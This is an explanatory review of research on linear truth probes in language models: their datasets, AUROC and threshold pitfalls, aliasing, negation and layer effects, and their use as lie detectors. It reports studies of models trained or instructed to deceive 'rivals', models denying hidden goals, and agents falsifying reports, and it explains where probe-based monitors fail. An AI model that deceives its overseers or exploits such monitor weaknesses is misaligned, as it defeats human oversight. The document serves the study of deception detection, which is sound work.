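# Whether truth probes trained on factual recall work on contested, normative and self-referential claims

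## What a truth probe is and what it is trained on

A truth probe is a small classifier that uses a language model's internal activations to score a statement as true or false. Most are recall probes, which researchers train on simple facts, such as which country a city is in, because the model has usually memorized such facts and nobody disputes the labels. Recall probes are often close to perfect on new facts of the same sort. What they measure on other kinds of statements is much less clear, because a true statement about a city is also one that most people believe, that fits the rest of the text, and that a listener would expect to hear.

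These properties do not always occur together. "The city of Paris is in France" is a recalled fact and has all of them. "Humans use only ten percent of their brains" is false but widely believed. "Paris is in Italy" is also false, but it follows if the preceding text says to suppose that Italy annexed Paris in 1900. "Eating meat is wrong" is a value judgement; people disagree about the answer, and philosophers disagree about whether there is a fact to get right. "I have no hidden goal", as the output of a language model, cannot be checked in a reference book. This last case matters most for safety, because a model that had picked up a bad goal in training might deny it, and a probe that detected the false denial would be very useful.

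### Activations and linear probes

A language model breaks its input into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and passes them through a stack of layers. Each layer produces a list of numbers for every token, a vector called an activation. *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs* (Poulis, Crovella and Terzi, 2026) mainly uses Llama-3.1-8B, an open model from Meta with 32 layers and 4,096 numbers in each activation. A ten-token sentence therefore produces 320 activations in this model, and anyone building a probe has to decide which to use.

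Probes usually read the activation at the last token, often the closing period. In these models the activation at a token can draw on earlier tokens but not on later ones, so only activations at the end of the sentence can reflect the whole claim. The choice of layer is less settled. Bao, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Probing the Geometry of Truth*, pick the layer where true and false statements lie furthest apart relative to the scatter within each group. Poulis and colleagues found that results depend so heavily on the layer that studying only one can mislead.

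Most truth probes are linear. If *h* is the activation, the probe computes

*p* = σ(*w*·*h* + *b*), where σ(*z*) = 1 / (1 + e^(−*z*)).

Here *w* is a list of weights as long as *h*. The product *w*·*h* multiplies the two lists entry by entry and adds up the results, *b* shifts the total up or down, and σ squeezes it into a number between 0 and 1, which is treated as the probability that the statement is true. Researchers train the probe by ordinary logistic regression. They collect activations for statements with known labels and adjust *w* and *b* until *p* is high for the true ones and low for the false ones. Geometrically, *w* is an arrow in 4,096-dimensional space, which researchers call the truth direction. The further an activation lies along the arrow, the higher the score.

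There is an even simpler way to get a direction. Average the activations of the true statements, average those of the false statements, and subtract:

θ = μ⁺ − μ⁻.

Marks and Tegmark (2023), in *The Geometry of Truth*, favored this difference of means over logistic regression. They argued that if the activations also vary along a second direction, unrelated to truth but not at right angles to the truth direction, logistic regression will tilt *w* to cancel the interference, a tilt that the difference of means avoids. The tilt helps sort the training data, but *w* no longer points along the truth direction. When the task is only to sort more statements of the same kind, Marks and Tegmark restore the correction by multiplying θ by the inverse of the data's covariance matrix. Under standard assumptions, the result matches logistic regression.

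### Good ranking, bad threshold

The most common score for a probe is AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen positive example (here, a true statement) scores above a randomly chosen negative one. If a probe scores three true statements at 0.95, 0.90 and 0.70, and three false ones at 0.80, 0.60 and 0.55, the true statement scores higher in eight of the nine possible true-false pairs. The exception is 0.70 against 0.80, so the AUROC is 8/9, or about 0.89. Guessing gives 0.5. A value well below 0.5 means that the probe separates the two groups but tends to score false statements higher.

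With a cutoff of 0.5, the same probe labels all six statements true, because all six scores are above 0.5. It classifies every true statement correctly but no false ones, so its balanced accuracy, the mean of the correct rates on the two classes, is 0.5, the same as chance. Moving the cutoff to 0.65 raises balanced accuracy to 0.83 without changing the ranking of the statements.

Azaria and Mitchell (2023), in *The Internal State of an LLM Knows When It's Lying*, ran into this problem with 245 sentences generated by OPT-6.7b, an early open model. Their best classifier had an AUROC of 0.76 but an accuracy of only 0.64 at the 0.5 cutoff, because it classified too many sentences as true. They then used 30% of the sentences to choose a better cutoff, near 0.88, which raised accuracy on the rest to 0.71. Choosing a cutoff this way requires labeled examples from the new setting, which someone looking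 for an unknown kind of lie does not have.

The alternative is to set the cutoff on ordinary text and hope that it works elsewhere. Cooney, Africa and Irving (2026), in *Did you lie?*, set theirs so that a lie detector flagged 1% of everyday chat responses, then applied it to models trained to conceal something. On those models, one of their probes had a median AUROC of 0.75 and a median balanced accuracy of 0.52. Even a probe with an excellent AUROC can miss many cases when the false-alarm rate must be low. In *AgentDecept* (2026), a benchmark of deception by AI agents, a probe for falsified reports reached an AUROC of 0.979, yet it caught 56.8% of the cases at a false-alarm rate of 2% and only 18.9% at a rate of 1%. AUROC is a fair measure of how much information a probe's score carries, but it doesn't reliably show whether the probe would work as an alarm.

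### The standard recall datasets

An influential early method used no truth labels. Burns, Ye and colleagues (2022), in *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision*, took yes-no questions and attached each answer in turn, giving a pair of statements *x*⁺ and *x*⁻ of which exactly one is true. They then searched for a probe that minimized

[*p*(*x*⁺) − (1 − *p*(*x*⁻))]² + min{*p*(*x*⁺), *p*(*x*⁻)}².

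The first term pushes the two probabilities to add up to one. The second pushes one of them toward zero, which stops the probe from scoring everything at 0.5. Averaged over ten datasets and five models, the probe's accuracy was 71.2%, against 67.2% for the models' own calibrated answers. When prompts opened with a string of wrongly answered questions, the accuracy of UnifiedQA, a question-answering model, fell from 80.4% to 70.9%, while the probe's held steady (82.1% without those questions, 83.8% with them). It seemed that a probe could recover a model's knowledge when its output is wrong.

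Azaria and Mitchell returned to using labels and built the first of the recall datasets still in use, with 6,084 sentences on cities, inventions, chemical elements, animals, companies and scientific facts. For most topics, they took a table of properties, turned an entry into a true sentence ("The atomic number of Hydrogen is 1"), and made a false one by using the value from another row ("The atomic number of Hydrogen is 34"). Their probe was a small neural network instead of a linear classifier, and they always tested it on a topic left out of its training. It averaged 71% accuracy on OPT-6.7b and 83% on Llama-2-7B. Accuracy varied widely by topic. On Llama-2-7B, it was 92% for cities and 69% for elements. Azaria and Mitchell guessed that the models' training data had included more text about cities.

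A probe may fail on a statement about indium because the model has no representation of truth, or because the model has learned little about indium. Marks and Tegmark designed their datasets to rule out the second explanation. They used only statements that their models very probably understood, with labels that no informed person would contest. They also used a single template for each dataset so that little varied apart from the truth value.

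| Subject | True example | False example |
|---|---|---|
| Cities | The city of Sevastopol is in Ukraine. | The city of Baghdad is in China. |
| Spanish–English translation | The Spanish word 'imaginar' means 'to imagine'. | The Spanish word 'silla' means 'neighbor'. |
| Number comparison | Eighty-one is larger than fifty-four. | Sixty-one is larger than seventy-four. |
| Companies (from Azaria and Mitchell) | ArcelorMittal has headquarters in Luxembourg. | Exxon Mobil engages in the provision of banking and financial services. |

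Marks and Tegmark chose cities with more than 500,000 people and names that no other city on the list shares. They drew the false countries in proportion to how often each country appears in the true sentences, so a sentence ending in "China" is no more likely to be true than any other. One of them, a Spanish speaker, checked the translations by hand and deleted the ambiguous ones. They also made negated versions with "not", and versions that join two statements with "and" or "or".

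Because a language model learns by predicting text, a "truth" probe might only be detecting which sentences are probable. Among the plain city statements, truth has a correlation of 0.85 with the probability that Llama-2-70B assigns to the sentence. Among the negated ones the correlation is −0.63, because after "The city of Paris is not in" the model still gives "France" the highest probability of any country. A probe that works on both sets is therefore tracking more than probability. Probes trained on ordinary text with likely or unlikely endings also did worse than chance on datasets where true sentences tend to be improbable.

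This simplicity is also a limitation. Marks and Tegmark acknowledge that, using only uncontroversial statements, they could not distinguish truth from related properties such as "commonly believed" or "verifiable". Every true statement about a city is also one that educated people accept. This is aliasing: two candidate labels agree on every training example, so no one can tell from the data which one the probe learned. Bao and colleagues, who reuse these datasets, likewise suspect that their probes capture an overlap between accepted belief and fact. The city sentences are still widely used, and Poulis and colleagues based their 2026 experiments on them.

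The signal a truth probe detects comes from the model rather than the probe. A probe has thousands of weights to adjust and might in principle find a pattern in anything, so Bao and colleagues gave Llama-3.1-8B random weights and trained four types of probe on its activations for statements about animals. On held-out statements, the AUROC ranged from 0.50 to 0.58, compared with 1.0 for all four types when the model had its real weights.

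### What Marks and Tegmark found

Their main evidence came from transfer, meaning how well a probe trained on one kind of statement performs on another without retraining. In the larger Llama-2 models, with 13 and 70 billion parameters, probes trained on number comparisons scored above 95% on statements about Spanish translations. The two subjects share almost no vocabulary, so the probes were probably using something fairly abstract.

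*How High Is 0.6?* (2026) rechecked these transfer figures against classifiers that use only the wording of the statements. For probes trained on city statements and their negations and tested on negated translations, wording alone gives an accuracy of 0.50. The published probes had 0.96 on the 13-billion-parameter model and 0.99 on the 70-billion one, so that result holds up. Probes trained only on "larger than" statements did worse when tested on "smaller than" statements, with accuracies of 0.07 and 0.55. A score of 0.07 is what one would expect from a probe that had mostly learned whether the first number is bigger, since that gives the right answer for "larger than" statements and the wrong one for "smaller than" statements. Probes trained on plain statements can go wrong on negated ones in a similar way. To address this, Marks and Tegmark trained probes on statements together with their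 opposites, which improved average transfer.

They also tried to show that the models use the direction. To find which activations affected the answer, they first ran a model on a prompt asking whether "The city of Chicago is in Canada" is true, ran it again with "Toronto" in place of "Chicago", and copied activations one at a time from the second run into the first. Copying activations at the end of the statement, around the closing punctuation, pushed the answer toward TRUE, and they trained their probes on activations from those positions.

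Then they intervened directly. They showed the model two labeled translation statements and a third without a label, and recorded how much more probability it gave to TRUE than to FALSE. They repeated the run after adding the probe's direction θ to the activations at the end of the third statement, scaled so that the average false statement would land where the average true one sits. The result is a fraction:

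effect = (gap for false statements after the push − gap before) / (gap for true statements − gap for false statements before).

An effect of 0 means the push changed nothing. An effect of 1 means the model called false statements true as confidently as it did true statements. For the 13-billion-parameter model, a difference-of-means direction learned from cities and their negations had an effect of 0.85 when used to make false statements look true, and 0.97 when used to make true statements look false. The logistic regression directions had effects of 0.33 and 0.52, although they classified statements about equally well.

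These effects are large, even though the direction was learned on statements about cities and applied to statements about Spanish words. But a control direction learned from likely and unlikely text, which is a poor truth classifier, still had effects of 0.70 and 0.54. Marks and Tegmark suggest this is because truth and probability correlate at 0.95 among the translation statements used in this test. The test shows that the direction learned on cities influences the model's answers, but it does not clearly show that this direction represents truth rather than something close to it.

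### Decoding, use and belief

Discussions of truth probes tend to conflate three questions that need different evidence: whether a probe can decode truth from the activations, whether the model uses the decoded information when it produces its answer, and whether the model believes the statement. AUROC on held-out statements is evidence only about decoding.

Testing whether a model uses the information a probe decodes requires an intervention, and the model can fail to use it even when the probe decodes it perfectly. In *The Truth Was Never Gone* (2026), a linear probe perfectly recovers a true-or-false bit from the activations of a 9-billion-parameter Gemma model that gives untruthful answers to a rival. Adding the probe's direction to the activations made at most 2 of 1,000 of those answers truthful, even when the added vector was longer than a typical activation. A Qwen model did respond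 to the same intervention, but at a greater strength than any tried on Gemma. *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* (Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues, 2026) reports a milder version of this result. Steering along a direction that separates true from false in every subject area tested slightly weakened a model's preference for correct answers. Steering along directions specific to one area mostly strengthened that preference, though the effects were small in both cases.

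Belief is harder still, since what counts as belief is partly a philosophical question. *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs* (2024) proposes four requirements for an internal representation to be belief-like: it should be accurate where the model ought to know the answer, coherent, so that a claim and its negation do not both come out true, uniform across subjects, and used by the model. A high AUROC on cities shows that a recall probe meets the accuracy requirement for one narrow subject, but does not show that it meets the others. Marks and Tegmark's results also provide some evidence on uniformity and use, but only for simple facts.

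### Truth probes and deception probes

A deception probe is also a classifier trained on activations, but its labels separate honest answers from dishonest ones. In one recipe that Cooney and colleagues test, sentences from Azaria and Mitchell's dataset follow an instruction to be honest or to deceive, with their last five words cut off. The label depends on the instruction, not on whether the sentence is true. In their own recipe, Cooney and colleagues instruct a model to be honest, to lie and then confess, or to lie and then insist on the lie, and ask it which country a famous city is in. They then ask a follow-up question like "did you lie in the last message?" and train the probe on the activation at the model's yes or no.

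The two kinds of probe should disagree in some cases. If a user pastes in a quiz that says Baghdad is in China, a truth probe should mark the statement as false, but the model has not deceived anyone. Honesty also depends on what the model believes, even when the model is wrong. Cooney and colleagues define lying as making a false statement while believing it to be false. *Telling FIBS* (Hollinsworth, Spies and colleagues, 2026) drops the requirement that the statement be false. It aims to detect "knowing falsehoods", which are statements the model believes are false, even if they turn out to be true. For example, if a model had wrongly learned that Sydney is the capital of Australia and answered "Canberra" to mislead, its answer would be a knowing falsehood even though it is correct.

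A model's beliefs about famous cities almost always match the truth, so a deception probe trained on statements about them has some of the ambiguity of a recall probe. Hollinsworth and colleagues trained their deception probes on 163,016 transcripts covering many kinds of deception, and these probes do much better than earlier ones when a model denies a hidden goal.

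## What true and false labels leave undecided

Recall probes are in doubt because a probe gets information about the facts only from its training labels. In *Still No Lie Detector for Language Models*, Levinstein and Herrmann (2023) point out that a probe therefore learns to predict the label, which is the same as predicting the truth only if every label is correct.

In recall data, labels for other properties would fit just as well as labels for truth. Suppose three researchers label the same thousand sentences about cities. One marks whether each sentence is true, another whether most educated people believe it, and the third whether a helpful assistant would be expected to agree with it. All three produce the same marks. Logistic regression depends only on the activations and the marks, so all three get the same probe, with the same *w* and *b*, whichever property they meant to label.

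Testing the probe on new cities does not show whether it detects truth or another property, such as common belief. The labels for these properties match on the new sentences too, so a probe that detects truth with 99% accuracy also detects common belief with 99% accuracy. Distinguishing the properties requires statements on which they differ, such as a false statement that most people believe. Statements that are neither true nor false are also useful. *The Trilemma of Truth in Large Language Models* (2025) proposes that a probe should abstain on them, and treats a confident true-or-false classification as a sign that the probe may have picked up a spurious correlation.

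Levinstein and Herrmann compare the problem to a familiar failure in image recognition. If every cow in the training photographs stands on grass and every camel on sand, a classifier can tell them apart perfectly by the ground alone. It may then label a cow on a beach as a camel.

The labels fit truth as well as they fit common belief, so recall probes may still be measuring truth. A probe can find only what the activations contain, and there is some reason to expect them to contain truth. Levinstein and Herrmann argue that tracking the truth can help a model predict text, much as an investor who cares only about profit still needs accurate beliefs about companies. *Emergence of Linear Truth Encodings in Language Models* (2025) uses a toy version of this idea. Each training sequence contains two factual statements that tend to be true or false together, so a model that detects an error in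 one can better predict the other. Models trained on this data learn to separate true from false linearly. But knowing what people commonly believe also helps predict what they write, so usefulness for prediction is a reason to expect the activations to contain either one.

### Why careful labeling does not remove the problem

Levinstein and Herrmann list properties that a probe could track and still do very well on Azaria and Mitchell's data, including "true and commonly believed", "true and socially acceptable to assert", "true or asserted in textbooks" and "accepted by the scientific community". Better data can rule out some of these, but they doubt that it can rule out all of them, because someone has to label the sentences. Nobody could confidently label some of their examples, such as "France is hexagonal" and "We are morally responsible for our choices". Leaving such sentences out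 makes the labels more reliable, but informed people agree on the statements that remain, so truth and informed agreement coincide in the dataset.

Wrong labels can even favor a probe that tracks something other than truth. Azaria and Mitchell's science sentences include the claim that humans have five senses, which is common in textbooks but not clearly true. If such a sentence is labeled "true", a probe for textbook claims will outscore a probe for truth. The city data also include a debatable case. Marks and Tegmark label "The city of Sevastopol is in Ukraine" as true, which follows the internationally recognized border, but Russia annexed the city in 2014.

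The problem is worst for statements that nobody can check, where a probe would be most useful. *Eliciting latent knowledge*, a 2021 report from the Alignment Research Center, describes an AI that predicts what a security camera will record. The AI may have information that the footage doesn't show, such as that someone has tampered with the camera. People could train a second system to report what information the AI has, using cases they can check. But in those cases, a system that reports the truth gives the same answers as one that reports what a person would conclude from the footage.

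Doing without labels does not help either. The method of Burns and colleagues checks a probe's probabilities only against each other: those for a statement and its negation should add up to one, and one of them should be close to zero. Levinstein and Herrmann note that for any property *P* of a statement *x*,

Pr(*x* is true and has *P*) + Pr(*x* is false or lacks *P*) = 1.

"True and commonly believed" can therefore pass this consistency test as easily as "true" can. Probes trained with the method on LLaMA-30b, a model from Meta with 33 billion parameters, met the training objective almost perfectly but were only 50% to 57% accurate. The method cannot score below 50%, so this is close to chance. At the last layer, one probe averaged 0.968 on sentences without a negation and 0.035 on sentences with one. It had mostly learned to detect the word "not", which distinguishes the two sentences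 in every pair.

### The negation test

Levinstein and Herrmann also tested ordinary labeled probes on negated sentences. They rebuilt Azaria and Mitchell's classifiers on LLaMA-30b and negated some of the original sentences, changing "The earth orbits the sun" to "The earth doesn't orbit the sun". Few of the original sentences contain a negation, and in an affirmative sentence, truth coincides with mentioning things that belong together, such as the earth and an orbit around the sun. Adding "not" reverses the truth value but leaves the same things mentioned, so the two no longer coincide.

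| Training sentences | Test sentences | Accuracy, last layer | Accuracy, fourth-last layer | Accuracy, eighth-last layer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Other subjects, affirmative | Science, affirmative | 0.826 | 0.821 | 0.810 |
| Other subjects, affirmative | Science, negated | 0.408 | 0.373 | 0.373 |
| All subjects, affirmative, plus negated company sentences | Science, negated | 0.526 | 0.568 | 0.601 |
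| Other subjects, affirmative | Companies, affirmative | 0.722 | 0.766 | 0.742 |
| Other subjects, affirmative | Companies, negated | 0.555 | 0.460 | 0.431 |
| All subjects, affirmative, plus negated science sentences | Companies, negated | 0.567 | 0.629 | 0.596 |

About half the negated sentences are true, so guessing would give an accuracy of roughly 0.5. Five of the six probes trained only on affirmative sentences did worse than that. Probes still failed when the training data included the affirmative versions of the test sentences along with negated sentences on another subject. Levinstein and Herrmann concluded that the probes had probably learned some feature that correlates with truth in the training sentences but not in slightly different ones.

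They expected more varied training data to produce better probes, and *Truth is universal* later explained the negation failure and largely repaired it. Their general objection still applies, because adding negated sentences rules out only one property that a probe might track instead of truth. Researchers have to think of any other such property before they can collect examples that rule it out.

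### A game with an ally and a rival

Ordinary sentences differ in many ways at once, so it is hard to tell which difference a probe has detected. In *The Truth Was Never Gone*, Dylan Jayabahu built a task in which the researcher controls exactly when the truth and the expected answer agree. The system prompt contains a secret bit, such as an access flag set to 1. The user claims to be an ally or a rival and asks for the value. The model is supposed to tell an ally the truth and give a rival the opposite value.

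The model answers with a single letter, and the prompt explains which letter stands for 0 and which for 1. The letters change on every trial. Otherwise "the model is about to output 1" would be one more property that always agreed with the expected answer. Here are the labels for a trial in which the bit is 1, L stands for 0 and K stands for 1:

| Label | What it records | Ally asks | Rival asks |
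|---|---|---|---|
| Truth | The secret bit | 1 | 1 |
| Prescribed answer | The bit for an ally, its opposite for a rival | 1 | 0 |
| Letter | Which of the two letters the model should give: 0 for the earlier one in the alphabet, 1 for the later one | 0 (K) | 1 (L) |
| Actual answer | The model's reply, translated back to a bit | Depends on the model | Depends on the model |

On ally trials, the truth label always matches the prescribed-answer label, which Jayabahu calls perfect aliasing. A truth probe trained only on these trials therefore has the same weights as a probe trained to detect the prescribed answer. On rival trials, the two labels are always opposite.

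The probe's two AUROC scores on rival trials are therefore tied together. Its AUROC for truth is the chance that a random rival trial with a bit of 1 scores above a random one with a bit of 0. For the prescribed answer, the positive examples are the trials with a bit of 0, because on those the model should answer 1. The AUROC is then the chance that a bit-0 trial scores above a bit-1 trial. In any pair one of the two scores is higher, and a tie counts as half for each, so

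AUROC for the prescribed answer = 1 − AUROC for truth.

Suppose a probe scores two bit-1 trials at 0.2 and 0.8, and two bit-0 trials at 0.5 and 0.9. The bit-1 trial scores higher in one of the four pairs, so the AUROC is 0.25 for truth and 0.75 for the prescribed answer, which reverses the labels.

This is arithmetic and would hold for any scores. Jayabahu confirmed it to within rounding error in 751 combinations of model setup and layer, which checks the code but provides no evidence about the models. It helps with interpreting the results, because a probe that fails completely at detecting truth on rival trials also detects the prescribed answer perfectly.

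### What the probes measured

Jayabahu used reinforcement learning to train Gemma-2-9B, an open model from Google, rewarding it for true answers to allies and false answers to rivals. The model then gave false answers in every rival trial and true answers in almost every ally trial. The probes were logistic regressions on the activation at the last token of the prompt, just before the model answers.

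At the final layer, probes trained on ally trials had an average AUROC for truth of 0.006 on rival trials, across three training runs. Probes trained on ally and rival trials together scored 1.000 in all three runs on the same activations, so a linear probe could still read the truth value from them. Someone who saw only the 0.006 might have concluded that the model had learned to hide the truth or had stopped representing it.

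Flipping the sign of the ally-trained probe would not have produced the same detector, because the flipped probe would rank rival trials correctly but ally trials backward. In four of the reward-trained models, the two probes' directions overlapped only partly at the final layer, with cosines between 0.53 and 0.59, where 1 means the same direction and −1 the opposite one.

Aliasing makes this kind of reversal possible but not inevitable. Two other models, based on Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B, had learned to give rivals the same answer whatever the bit was, and their ally-trained probes scored 0.815 and 0.969 for truth. The result also depends on the layer. In one of the Gemma runs, the ally-trained probe ranked rival trials perfectly at earlier layers, then fell to 0.354 at layer 26 of 42 and 0.008 at layer 27. The trials and labels were the same at every layer, so the difference came from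 the activations.

*Eliciting Latent Knowledge from "Quirky" Language Models* (Mallen, Brumley and colleagues, 2023) reports an earlier, more encouraging result. Mallen and colleagues trained 96 models to answer correctly when the prompt named "Alice" and to make systematic mistakes when it named "Bob". In the addition task, for example, Bob accepts a sum whose first digit is one too high. They trained the probes only on Alice's prompts and noted that the probes might learn to track either the correct answer or the model's upcoming output. On Bob's prompts, probes in the middle layers usually followed the correct answer. The best method recovered 89% of the gap in AUROC between truthful and untruthful contexts. Probes in later layers were less predictable, which fits the pattern in Jayabahu's Gemma run.

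A probe may also track the model's judgement of its answer rather than whether the answer is true. Lu (2026), in *Diagnosing Correctness Probes under Self-Judgement Confounding*, had four models answer questions on mathematics and films, then asked each whether its answer was correct. The model's judgement usually matches the answer's correctness, so Lu looked at cases where the model was confident but mistaken about its answer. The probe was a difference of means between correct and incorrect answers, fitted on one subject and tested on the other. In all eight tests, it tended to rank wrong answers that the model had judged correct above correct answers that it had judged wrong, with AUROCs from 0.567 to 0.874. Because Lu selected cases where judgement and correctness differed, the results do not show how often a probe would go wrong in ordinary use.

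This result is plainly bad for fact-checking but could be good for lie detection, because whether a statement is a lie depends on what the model believes. However, the model's verdict may reflect commitment to an answer it has already given, and Lu's measure does not distinguish that from a judgement about whether the answer is correct.

### Two probes, the same trials

Researchers often train a new probe for each model or prompt and compare the scores. Jayabahu shows that this practice can create differences that a single probe would not find. The experiment gave Llama-3.1-8B, with no extra training, 15 versions of a system prompt about how to treat rivals, from a hint to a strict order to lie. In this version of the game, the answer was the digit 0 or 1.

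When Jayabahu trained a separate probe on the ally trials for each of 14 prompts, the AUROCs for truth on rival trials ranged from 0.080 to 1.000. A single frozen probe, trained on the ally trials for a fifteenth prompt, scored between 0.875 and 1.000 on all 14. The two approaches differed most on the strictest prompt, where the probe trained on that prompt scored 0.080 and the frozen one scored 0.986 on the same rival trials. Both had classified every held-out ally trial for that prompt correctly, so either would have passed the usual check.

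The low score did not come from more frequent lying. With another prompt, the model deceived rivals at almost the same rate (80.3% of trials, against 80.5%), and the refitted probe scored 0.998. Freezing a probe does not always give the better answer, either. When Jayabahu applied probes trained on a task where the bit was stated in the prompt to one where the model had to infer it, the AUROC fell as low as 0.282, while probes trained on the new task reached 1.000.

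### How far the result goes

The main weakness of the ally and rival game is that the system prompt contains the answer. A probe with an AUROC of 1.000 may be reading a copy of the prompt that the model has carried forward. In the Gemma model, the bit stated in the prompt was perfectly readable by layer 4.

Jayabahu therefore tried a version where the model has to work out the bit. One prompt gives the lengths of two queues, 74 and 21 items, and sets the bit to 1 if the first queue is shorter. On a Gemma model instructed to deceive rivals, a probe trained on both kinds of trial stayed at chance through layer 16 and reached 1.000 by layer 24. The delay is evidence against simple copying. But reinforcement learning failed in all three attempts to teach a model to treat allies and rivals differently on this task, and the instructed models lied only some of the time. The most striking result,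 a near-zero score on a model trained to lie every time, was therefore found only when the bit was given in the prompt.

The training sets behind the 0.006 and 1.000 results differed in size as well as in their mix of trials. The probes trained on both kinds of trial had 700 examples, while those trained only on ally trials had about 350. Jayabahu did not run a comparison with equal numbers, so it is unclear how much of the improvement came from separating the labels.

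Finally, decoding the bit does not show that the model believes anything about it. Levinstein and Herrmann give the example of a man whose uncle is always wrong about the stock market. The man can make excellent forecasts by reversing whatever his uncle says, but the uncle believes the opposite of those forecasts and buys stocks accordingly. A probe can likewise extract accurate information that the model does not use, as the failed attempt to steer Gemma suggests.

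### Reading a score below 0.5

Other researchers have reported AUROCs of 0.376 and 0.374 for probes on models that deceive. Jayabahu claims only that a low score is not enough by itself to show that a model has lost or hidden the truth, not that aliasing explains these figures. A score far below 0.5 is evidence that the probe detects something related to truth.

The researcher should first check whether the score is stable. Three runs of one instructed Qwen model with 7 billion parameters gave 0.205, 0.479 and 0.531, so a single low result may mean little. If the reversal persists, the researcher should look for a property that matched truth throughout the training data but opposes it in the test data. In the game that property is the prescribed answer, and in the negation test it may be little more than the choice of words. The researcher should then train another probe on examples where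 truth and this property disagree, and report its score beside that of the original, frozen probe. If the new probe succeeds on held-out examples, the information was present and the original probe decoded it incorrectly. If it fails, the information may be missing, or a linear probe may be unable to extract it.

This procedure requires labeled examples of the model deceiving someone, which may not exist if nobody has yet caught the model lying.

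## Negated, compound and harder factual statements

Factual statements are a good test of how well a recall probe generalizes, because researchers can modify them and still know which versions are true. They can take a sentence about a city and negate it, join it to a second sentence, or make its truth depend on a count. If a probe fails on these variations, there is little reason to trust it on a model's statements about its own goals.

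### Two directions instead of one

Levinstein and Herrmann showed that probes trained on affirmative sentences often do worse than chance on negated ones. Bürger, Hamprecht and Nadler later explained why in *Truth is universal* (2024). They found that true and false statements separate within a plane in activation space rather than along a single line. True statements lie further than false ones along one direction in the plane, the general truth direction, whether or not they are negated. Along the other direction, true statements lie further than false ones when they are affirmative but less far when they are negated. The plane appeared in several models, including Gemma-7B, LLaMA2-13B and LLaMA3-8B.

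A little algebra shows how this produces the failure. Let *a* be the difference of means for affirmative statements and *n* the one for negated statements. If *g* is the general direction and *f* the one that flips, then

*a* = *g* + *f* and *n* = *g* − *f*.

A difference-of-means probe trained only on affirmative statements points along *a*. When it scores negated statements, the average true one beats the average false one by

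*a*·*n* = (*g* + *f*)·(*g* − *f*) = |*g*|² − |*f*|².

The probe tends to rank true negated statements above false ones when *g* is longer than *f*, and below them when *f* is longer. When the two are equally long, it does no better than chance on average.

In *The Anatomy of a Truth Direction*, Vicidomini (2026) found a clear case of backward ranking in Qwen2.5-1.5B, a small open model. The cosine between *a* and *n* was −0.415, so the two pointed partly in opposite directions. A direction learned from affirmative statements had an AUROC of 0.981 on new affirmative statements and 0.079 on negated ones. The general direction scored 0.954 on the same negated statements.

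Training a probe on both affirmative and negated statements cancels out the part of the signal that flips under negation. Bürger and colleagues built a detector this way and reported 94% accuracy, both on factual statements and on lies that a model generated in more realistic scenarios. For a while, this looked like a fairly complete account of negation.

### What changes from layer to layer

Bürger and colleagues analyzed a single layer. Poulis and colleagues trained a separate probe at every layer of Llama-3.1-8B and found that performance on negated sentences depended on the layer. From layer 4 onward, probes trained on plain city sentences were nearly perfect on new sentences of the same kind. On negated city sentences, the probes from layers 4 to 10 had an AUROC close to 0, but probes from the middle layers, trained on the same plain sentences, did well.

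The relative strength of the two directions changes over the same layers. At layer 7, the flipping direction explains about 38% of the variance related to truth and the general direction about 10%. At layer 12, which Bürger and colleagues studied, each explains about 33%. By layer 16, the general direction explains more than the flipping direction, whose share is falling. This is roughly what the formula above would predict, with backward ranking in the early layers and correct ranking in the later ones. Poulis and colleagues conclude that the plane reflects a transitional stage in the model's processing and is not a universal property of truth directions.

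They also describe the early probes as mainly capturing polarity, meaning whether a sentence contains a negation. Polarity can't fully explain what these probes do, because none of the plain training sentences contains a "not", and a probe that detected only negation could not separate the true ones from the false ones. More likely, the probes detect whether the city and the country belong together, and the early layers have not yet combined this match with the "not".

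Testing on more sentences like the training ones would not have revealed any of this, since layers 4 and 16 both look excellent on plain city sentences. Such tests can easily mislead. Vicidomini's 0.079, for example, came from a layer chosen using only affirmative statements (layer 14, about halfway through the model).

The best layer also shifts with the form of the sentence. In *When Truthful Representations Flip Under Deceptive Instructions?*, Long, Fu and colleagues (2025) trained probes on affirmative and negated statements and tested them on fourteen other datasets, including sentences with "and" or "or" and facts on open-ended topics. The probes transferred, but on LLaMA-3.1-8B their accuracy peaked at layer 16, two layers deeper than on the simple templates. On Gemma-2-9B, Bürger and colleagues' detector plateaued from layer 21, while logistic regression was more erratic.

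### Counting and arithmetic

Negation reverses a statement's truth value, but judging the statement still requires looking up only one fact. Poulis and colleagues built a series of increasingly difficult tasks to test what happens when more work is needed. Every factual task uses the same set of city locations, so the harder ones do not require more obscure knowledge. The table gives an example of each task, some shortened.

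| Task | What the model has to do | Example of a true statement |
|---|---|---|
| F0 | Recall one fact | The city of Paris is in France. |
| F1 | Recall one fact and apply "not" | The city of Paris is not in Australia. |
| F2 | Recall two facts and combine them | Paris is in France and Dortmund is in Germany. |
| F3 | Count over two cities | Exactly 2 of the following cities are in France: Paris, Marseille. |
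| F4 | Count over five cities | Exactly 2 of the following cities are in Germany: Athens, Paris, Munich, Beijing, Dortmund. |
| F5 | Keep two counts over six cities | Exactly 2 are in Germany and 1 in Greece: Athens, Paris, Munich, Beijing, Berlin, Boston. |
| A1 | One arithmetic operation | 37 + 15 = 52 |
| A2 | Two operations | (37 + 15) − 4 = 48 |
| A3 | Three operations | (37 + 15)/(12 − 8) = 13 |

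The false equations miss the right answer by at most 10, so a model cannot reject them just because the number looks absurd.

When Poulis and colleagues trained and tested a probe on the same task, it scored close to perfectly on F0 to F3 from the early or middle layers. F3 looks like counting but has a shortcut, since "exactly 2" of two cities just means both of them. On F4 and F5, which have no such shortcut, and on arithmetic, the probe could read the truth only in later layers, and less well. At layer 25, a probe trained on F4 had an AUROC of 0.82 on new F4 statements. The score dropped when the list grew from two cities to three, and changed little more with four or five.

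Transfer between tasks was even worse. The probe trained on F0 did well on F1 and F2 but poorly on real counting. A probe trained on F3 scored only 0.57 on F4, compared with 0.82 for a probe trained on F4. In arithmetic, a probe trained on single operations worked well on new single operations but lost much of its accuracy on two operations and even more on three. A probe trained on two operations stayed below 0.65 on three.

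The model may work out the answer and represent its truth along a different direction, or it may not have worked out the answer by the time it reaches the final period. The gap between 0.57 and 0.82 supports the first explanation for F4, because the activations held information that the F3 probe missed. But 0.82 is well short of perfect, and a probe cannot recover a count that the model never made. Poulis and colleagues did not analyze the model's own answers, so it is unclear how often Llama-3.1-8B can count the cities correctly without writing anything down. The harder statements are also longer, which could itself affect the results.

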